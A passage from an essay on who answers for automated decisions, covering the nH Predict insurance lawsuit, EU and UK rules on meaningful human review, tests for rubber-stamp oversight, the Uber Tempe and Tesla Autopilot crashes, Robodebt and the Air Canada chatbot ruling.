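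The denial letters cannot settle whether reviewers gave their real reasons. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' judgment. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, and identify the members of its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to hand over the source code or data. The staff records can show what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the tool, which is better evidence of why reviewers agreed with it than the reasons they wrote down.

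No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* mentions further scheduling orders. In August 2026 the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits challenges to prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had known for years that they claimed to have overpaid for their insurance.

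### How European law looks for a real review

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities rule out the crudest version of this by requiring the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

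In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could get an explanation from neither company, since the agency would not owe her one and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

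This test depends on what caused the refusal, not on who signed it. If the benefits office added an officer who refused nearly every claim with a low score, its decisions would probably still count as automated. The test is less good at distinguishing between an officer who follows the model after reading each file and finding no reason to depart from its recommendation, and one who follows it without opening the file, because both draw strongly on the score.

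In February 2025 the same court ruled on what a company must then explain, in a case about an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of her credit score. The company must describe, in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A formula alone is not enough, and neither would be a plausible story about why someone like her might be a bad risk.

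The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. The Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people, hear their objections and offer human intervention on request. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as medical records, and those limits would apply to a disability claim.

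The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, avoids part of the problem. Borrowers have a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also took part, so they don't have to prove that the first reviewer merely approved the automated result. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, give their own view, and ask the lender to review its decision. But the employee who handles the request will know that the application was refused, which may influence him as the AI's findings influenced the radiologists.

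### Tests an office can run

The benefits office could run several tests to find out whether its officers' reviews are real, without waiting for a court to do so. People can game all of these tests.

| Test | Warning sign | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Almost no overrides in thousands of claims | Officers override a few claims at random, or managers set a quota |
| Time per case | A few seconds for a long file | Officers leave the file open while they do something else |
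| Reasons before the recommendation | Officers reach different answers when they see the recommendation first | Officers write vague first notes, or the recommendation leaks through a summary |
| Planted errors | Officers sign recommendations that are plainly wrong | Managers plant only obvious errors, or colleagues warn each other |
| Reversals on appeal | Tribunals overturn many refusals | Managers make appeals hard, or pay before a tribunal rules |

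An override rate means little unless someone checks which claims the officer overrode. The officer who follows her own view only when a scan is bad overrides 430 of the 10,000 claims, leaving 550 errors. An officer who overrode 430 claims at random would have the same rate, but she would replace about 396 correct decisions and fix only 34 wrong ones, leaving about 1,160 errors. A low rate could mean that the model is good, that the officer isn't reading the claims, or that she works under a target like NaviHealth's.

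Time per case is better at exposing a sham review than at proving a real one, because nobody can read a medical file in a second, but someone can spend ten minutes on it without thinking. In a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that its doctors denied claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites the news organisation ProPublica's count of more than 300,000 denials in two months. At one a second, those would take about 83 hours in total across all the doctors.

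The most informative test is to have an officer record her answer and reasons before she sees the recommendation. Doing this for every claim would be expensive, but the office could do it for 500 claims chosen at random. If her errors and the model's are independent, she should disagree with the model on about 103 of them. If she then departs from the recommendation only 10 times on 500 similar claims where she sees it first, it has changed her answer on roughly 90 of those claims.

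She may be right to defer, so that is not proof of misconduct. But what she wrote about the doctors' letters on those 90 claims cannot be the whole reason for the outcome. For the test to work, the office has to keep the model's recommendation from influencing anything she sees before she gives her first answer, including the order of her queue and any summary of the file written by a language model. It also must not punish her for wrong first answers, or she will learn to avoid definite ones.

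The office can test the same thing more directly by planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many an officer catches, holding back the letters so that no claimant is harmed. An officer who signs a planted refusal and writes a paragraph of medical reasons for it has done much the same as the people who explained why they had chosen the wrong face.

Appeals can mislead in either direction. The Minnesota plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are overturned, and headlines have reported this as a 90% error rate. But they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, which don't show whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. Those may be sounder, because the patients with the strongest cases are probably the ones who appeal. The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of paying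 the few claims that reach the last stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, an insurer could have a high reversal rate and still never face a binding ruling on how it decides claims.

### Do the real reasons matter?

The first of two good replies to this is that people who decide without a machine rationalize too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings they thought was best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality, and none mentioned the position. An officer working alone who refuses a claim because the previous file was an obvious fraud will not write that in the letter either.

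People don't always report their own reasons reliably, which weakens the argument that only a human decider can explain a decision. But deciding alone still differs from signing off on an AI decision. An officer working alone has to get from the file to an answer, so the evidence usually plays some part in her decision. An officer who receives the answer first can approve it without considering the evidence, and the decision letter won't show whether she considered it.

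The other reply is that the claimant needs a justified decision, whatever caused it. A proof is no worse if the mathematician first guessed the theorem in a dream. If the letters in the claimant's file do not show a lasting loss of function, the refusal is correct even if the officer found this out only after agreeing to refuse.

American courts largely take this view, normally refusing to question officials about their thinking and reviewing the reasons on the record instead. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that judges cannot repeat the work of expert agencies, so the law relies on records and stated reasons, and courts often ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. But in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it after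 making up their minds.

The reply is weaker for decisions that take judgment than for those that follow a fixed rule, because the same file can often reasonably support either a refusal or an approval. The stated reasons then show that the decision was permissible, but not why one claimant was refused and another with a similar file was approved.

A decision is also hard to correct when the stated reasons did not produce it. Ross and Herman reported on Gary Bent, whose insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used NaviHealth to manage his care after brain surgery. His wife appealed two attempts to stop paying for his nursing home and won both times. A third denial arrived a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. NaviHealth declined to comment on his care, and the third denial may have had new grounds. But if an estimated date drives the denials, a family can refute every reason in every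 letter and still receive another denial. The office has the same difficulty learning from its mistakes. If the model ignores badly scanned letters and officers explain each refusal as "insufficient medical evidence", nobody will find the fault by reading the explanations.

Caputo distinguishes identifying who is responsible for an action from understanding the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind it. The claimant learns only the officer's name from a signature. The office could tell her more by having the officer record that the model recommended a refusal, how often the model is right about claims like hers, which documents the officer personally read, and whether the officer would have decided differently without the model. Many officers would find the last part uncomfortable to write, and the claimant would have good grounds for an appeal if they left it blank.

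## Who takes the blame when the human overseer had little control?

A tribunal reviewing a refusal sees the officer's name on the letter, but it may not learn that she had forty seconds for the file or that the director chose a model that misreads scans. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator can absorb the blame, but this protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

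### How pilots came to answer for the autopilot

Elish's two main examples are a plane crash and a nuclear accident. For decades, a US federal rule has made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. In older aircraft the pilot's controls moved the plane directly, but in a modern Airbus they send commands to a computer, which normally blocks any that would take the plane outside safe limits. In a 1986 newspaper article, an expert promised that the first such airliner would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Much of the control had moved to the computer and its designers, but the law and the public still treated the pilot as the person flying the plane.

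Safety certification made the mismatch worse. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then takes over badly, the official record shows a human error and no fault in the machine. Yet research has found that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency and lose skills when a machine does the work.

In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computer stopped protecting the plane against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Eventually the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning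 came back whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft and the pilots' training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. The plane still had the old sensors, and one CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about their icing problem and had begun replacing them.

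The pilots did make fatal mistakes, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. She finds the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed the operators. But a jammed valve was draining the cooling water, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank.

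Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press reported a computer error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have known about it. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely right after a highly publicised accident, and when the operator seems to have been able to act.

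Refused benefits rarely make the news, so a benefits officer is less exposed to publicity than a pilot. But a single wrong refusal looks like the officer's mistake, even when it is one of two hundred refusals of people with badly scanned letters, which together look like a fault in the model. A tribunal that hears one appeal at a time may never see the pattern.

### Who answered for the crash in Tempe?

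Santoni de Sio and Mecacci used the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona to argue that the legal process focused too narrowly on the human operator. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash in detail.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table shows the last seconds before the collision, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

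| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
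| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, with a crash imminent, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down gently | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to expect them. The engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash, not to make it less severe.

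Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber and Volvo thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But her lawyers later argued that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

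Vasquez is therefore an awkward example of a moral crumple zone. She could have prevented the death, and she knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. She meets both the control condition and the epistemic condition, so she deserves some blame.

But the NTSB also found that Uber had made her lapse more likely. People are poor at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, but supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras. The division that ran the tests had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture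 and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

The county where Herzberg died passed the charging decision to Yavapai County because its own attorney's office had worked with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found no basis for criminal charges against the company and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had argued that Uber should share the blame, but in a criminal case against her he could offer this only as a reason for a lighter sentence.

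Uber settled with Herzberg's family and, Fortune (2019) reported, soon closed its testing programme in Arizona. When it resumed testing elsewhere, it put two operators in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. But only the operator in the driver's seat faced criminal charges, and no forum required the managers who had removed the second operator to defend that choice in public.

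### A jury that divided the fault

Unlike a criminal court, a civil jury can assign shares of fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

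Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v Tesla* found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million.

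In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where several groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the case as pending, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install features not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

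The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can cause the smaller part of a harm and still have behaved recklessly. It matters more whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to deserve punishment, and the foundation also denies that it was.

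The dispute is partly about how much driver inattention a manufacturer must plan for. If it only has to build a car that works when the driver pays attention, the driver takes the blame for every lapse the design encourages. But a duty to prevent every lapse would too easily excuse a driver who chooses to search for his phone at 62 miles per hour. By dividing the fault, the jury could hold both McGee and Tesla responsible.

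### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on whether people can do this. He concluded that people mostly cannot, because they don't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when they shouldn't.

Green thinks ineffective oversight is worse than useless. A benefits director who wants to use a doubtful model can assure parliament that an officer reviews every refusal. This makes the model look acceptable without improving it, and when the model fails, the director and the developer can blame the officer. So oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems and move accountability from the people who chose them to frontline staff.

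He would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would put the burden on the director, who can cancel the algorithm, instead of the officer, who can only change its decisions one at a time.

Defenders of oversight rules can accept much of this. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for designing oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that people may get the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. But they still see oversight as a safeguard against risks that technical measures cannot remove, as long as no one person has to do all of it. They divide it among people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch for faults across many cases and can change the system, and people who enforce the rules.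 In the Uber car, Vasquez was supposed to provide the first kind of oversight. Regular checks of the driver videos would have provided some of the second, but Uber rarely made them.

The European Union's AI Act also divides the work of oversight between the developers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

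These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The legal duties fall on the organisations, which addresses part of Green's criticism. An officer without training or authority could cite Article 26 in her defence, although neither article gives her immunity. A deployer that breaks the rule risks a fine, but each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies.

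The Tempe crash suggests that these requirements may not be enough. Vasquez had completed a training programme of at least three weeks and could take control at any moment. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge about the system as a factor. But her task was one that people can't do well for hours on their own. A court might decide that removing the second operator denied her the support that Article 26 requires, but unlike Green's proposal, neither article requires the deployer to prove that its overseers catch errors.

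### How observers divide the blame

In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. For the bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI system had also missed it, and about 73% when the AI had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were about 65%, 64% and 79%. A radiologist whose AI agreed with her therefore gained little protection, while one who had overruled it was worse off than if she had worked without AI.

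This adds to the pressure on the benefits officer to defer. A forum that hears only about her failures will not learn about the overrides that helped people. But jurors in the brain bleed case were more lenient when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, and a benefits office could give a tribunal the same kind of information about its model.

Another experiment, published in 2020 by Edmond Awad and colleagues, comes closer to Elish's concern. It described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that juries might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars, and suggested setting safety standards through national laws instead.

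The evidence is mixed. Peng Liu and Yong Du reported in 2022 that participants tended to blame the automation more than the human it worked with. These studies used written scenarios, and people may judge differently after watching a video of a driver looking at her lap. Observers' judgments also don't measure how responsible the overseer feels. In the drone experiment, people felt less responsible when the software left them only one action.

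### Clearing the person in the driver's seat

The United Kingdom has passed the kind of national law that Awad and colleagues recommended. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. She remains responsible for other things, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

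Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The entity must be financially sound and able to meet its obligations. If the car drives badly, the government can fine the entity, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, including for senior managers. Because the responsible party is known before anything goes wrong, investigators do not have to start with the person nearest the crash.

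The protection ends a set period after the car asks the user to take over, and she becomes responsible for the driving again even if she has not responded. This resembles the certification rule for autopilots and has the same weakness. If the period is too short for someone who was reading, or she misses the warning, she could still become a moral crumple zone. That risk depends largely on how long the government makes the period and how it tests the warnings.

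The Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, so the person using it remains the driver. It would not have protected Vasquez either, because the system Vasquez was testing had not been approved to drive unwatched. Drivers who must still supervise a partly automated car keep full legal responsibility.

Most of the Act, which became law in May 2024, is not yet in operation. The immunity depends on an authorisation scheme that ministers must set up through regulations. In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of taxi and bus services without safety drivers from spring 2026. On that timetable, no private driver in Britain has the immunity yet.

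## Can an institution answer for a decision that none of its staff made?

Britain's law on self-driving cars makes a company answer for how a car drives, although nobody from the company is at the wheel. A benefits office could answer for its model's refusals in the same way. The simplest argument for this is that people decided to automate. No officer refused the claimant, but an analyst chose to treat an unreadable letter as no letter, the director signed the contract and set the cut-off, and a minister approved the budget. The tribunal can still ask who decided that the office would refuse people with her score without reading their letters.

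So many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is in charge, or everyone together, distorts responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

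Thompson (2014) later argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that we can often find more people responsible than we expect if we describe the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from an oil spill, but somebody skipped a safety check on the well. Likewise, somebody at the benefits office decided not to test the model on scanned letters. Thompson also thinks that managers cannot plead ignorance merely because they did not foresee a particular slip, since some kinds of slip are so common that a competent manager expects them. But he accepts that the blame we can fairly assign may still add up to less than the harm.

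### When the organisation is the agent

One way to deal with the remainder is to hold the organisation itself responsible. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, yet no one was held legally responsible to an appropriate extent, because the law focused on individual guilt.

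List argues that some organisations are agents. We cannot explain what a firm or a state does without treating it as acting on beliefs and goals, and he takes this as a provisional reason to think that it really has them. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can judge right and wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and controls its choices. Organisations can meet these conditions through compliance departments and ethics committees, for example. A benefits office meets the condition about judgment if its appeals unit considers objections and can change the office's practice, but not if the office answers every objection with the same letter.

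An office can also have access to knowledge that no single member has. Suppose a clerk knows that many scans are unreadable and an engineer knows that the model ignores unreadable scans, but they have never spoken. Neither could foresee the wrongful refusals that result, though the office could have foreseen them by bringing the two together.

List extends the theory to AI. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same conditions, though he thinks early systems do not come close. He would let organisations use autonomous systems for high-stakes decisions only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it, so that nobody could escape responsibility by blaming the algorithm. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding when there are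 other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability plausibly fills a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. If so, signing such an agreement would not make the benefits office responsible, though it would make any responsibility the office already had easier to enforce.

### Remorse and punishment

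An office cannot feel regret, even if its director apologises on its behalf. A claimant who wants someone to feel bad about what happened can get that only from a person. But much of what people want from remorse is conduct, such as admitting the mistake, repairing the harm and not repeating it. An office can do all of these, and it can keep a promise after everyone who made it has retired.

The sceptic has a stronger point about punishment, because a fine on the benefits office comes out of public money, and perhaps out of other claimants' services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute over whether we can blame a group for what a few members did without treating the others unjustly. Thompson agrees that individual members bear many of the consequences when we hold an organisation responsible. He adds that holding only the organisation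 responsible treats careful and careless members alike. He would still fine organisations, but wants to hold individuals responsible too.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long it can take an institution to answer for decisions that none of its staff made. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

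Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services spread the yearly income in the tax office's records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had declared her income correctly. If she could not, it demanded repayment.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 by working for half the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and claimed benefits only in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her income evenly at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed. To clear herself she might need payslips from years earlier, since the scheme went back to 2010. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert witness, points out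 that averaging suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year cover different months.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised officials to develop the proposal in February 2015, and that a Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals in his portfolio. The document ministers received did not mention averaging or the 2014 advice from lawyers at the Department of Social Services that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

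The Anti-Corruption Commission considered what would have happened if Morrison, the minister, had asked why his department no longer thought the scheme needed new legislation. The head of the department would presumably have asked Serena Wilson, a senior colleague, and she would have asked an official called Kimber. But Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had told Kimber that the scheme would not use averaging. Morrison would have received a reassuring but wrong answer, and Withnell would have been the only person in the chain who was lying.

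By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that the debts were inaccurate and perhaps unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Ombudsman investigated. Wilson misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice, and in April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law. The department then resumed it. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal, including Terry Carney, ruled against the department in individual cases. But the tribunal did not publish these rulings and the department did not appeal, so other recipients could not rely on them.

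The government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year. In June 2020 Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme (APRA, 2024). The government settled a class action that year without admitting liability. It cancelled or refunded about A$1.76 billion in debts and paid A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 per person.

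Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many recipients did not have steady incomes. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and he cited the saying that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

A new government then set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also linked the scheme to at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The victims' lawyers used the new evidence to appeal against the 2020 settlement, as iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt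 victims* describes. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation, subject to the court's approval.

The table counts the years from the Cabinet committee's approval.

| Stage of accountability | Forum | What it delivered | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Ombudsman, 2017 | A misleading account | 2 |
| Information | Royal Commission, 2022–23 | The documents | 8 |
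| Justification and questions | Royal Commission, 2022–23 | Officials and ministers questioned in public | 8 |
| Judgment | Federal Court, 2019 | A finding that the scheme was unlawful | Nearly 5 |
| Judgment | Royal Commission, 2023 | Findings on how it happened and why | 8 |
| Consequences for the government | Federal Court, 2020–21 | Refunds and A$112 million | 5 to 6 |
| Consequences for the government | Settlement, 2025 | A further A$475 million, if approved | 10 |
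| Consequences for individuals | Public Service Commission, 2024 | Findings of misconduct | 9 |
| Consequences for individuals | National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 | Two findings of corruption, no prosecutions | 11 |

The institution was able to repay victims much of their money about two years before anyone had to explain the scheme to them under questioning, but it paid much more after that explanation.

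The consequences for individuals were slower and smaller. The Australian Public Service Commission, which enforces the officials' code of conduct, found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code, but it could not penalise those who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former officials could face a disciplinary finding. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but later found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either case to prosecutors, because key admissions from its hearings could not be used in a criminal trial.

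Those two findings are about lying to colleagues and to the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission found nobody corrupt for running an unlawful scheme, which it regarded as serious maladministration but not necessarily corruption. It concluded that Morrison, who had dozens of proposals to take through Cabinet in a few weeks, was entitled to rely on his department. That seems fair to him, but it leaves the claimants with a minister who was formally responsible but not at fault, the problem Thompson described in 1980.

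### From a formula to a model

Robodebt's central step was a division by 26, which involved no learning from data and which anyone could check by hand. The scheme still ran for more than four years because officials left the legal advice out of the document that ministers saw, and later misled the Ombudsman about it. An explainable model would not protect claimants from a department that behaves like this.

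The human choices would look much the same with an AI system. People chose to make recipients prove their innocence, to rush the timetable and to go ahead without independent legal advice. Forums can examine choices like these without understanding any software.

Errors would be harder to find and correct in the benefits model than in Robodebt. Lawyers and journalists could see what was wrong with Robodebt because a recipient with her payslips could show the error in a few lines. A claimant refused by the benefits model has only the refusal to go on. The Royal Commission recommended that departments make their algorithms available for independent experts to examine. That works well for a formula, but an expert could learn little from a model's millions of learned numbers unless she could also run tests on them. To correct Robodebt, the Australian government could identify the debts that relied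 on averaging and cancel them all. If the benefits model gave too little weight to certain letters, the office might have to decide thousands of claims again to find out which decisions this had changed.

### A chatbot and an agent

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

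In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, the tribunal ordered it to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

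Fifteen months after the conversation, the tribunal found the company careless without identifying a careless employee or learning how the chatbot worked. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. The chatbot's mistake was also easy to see because another page contradicted it, whereas a refusal that depends on how much weight a doctor's letter deserves cannot be checked that way.

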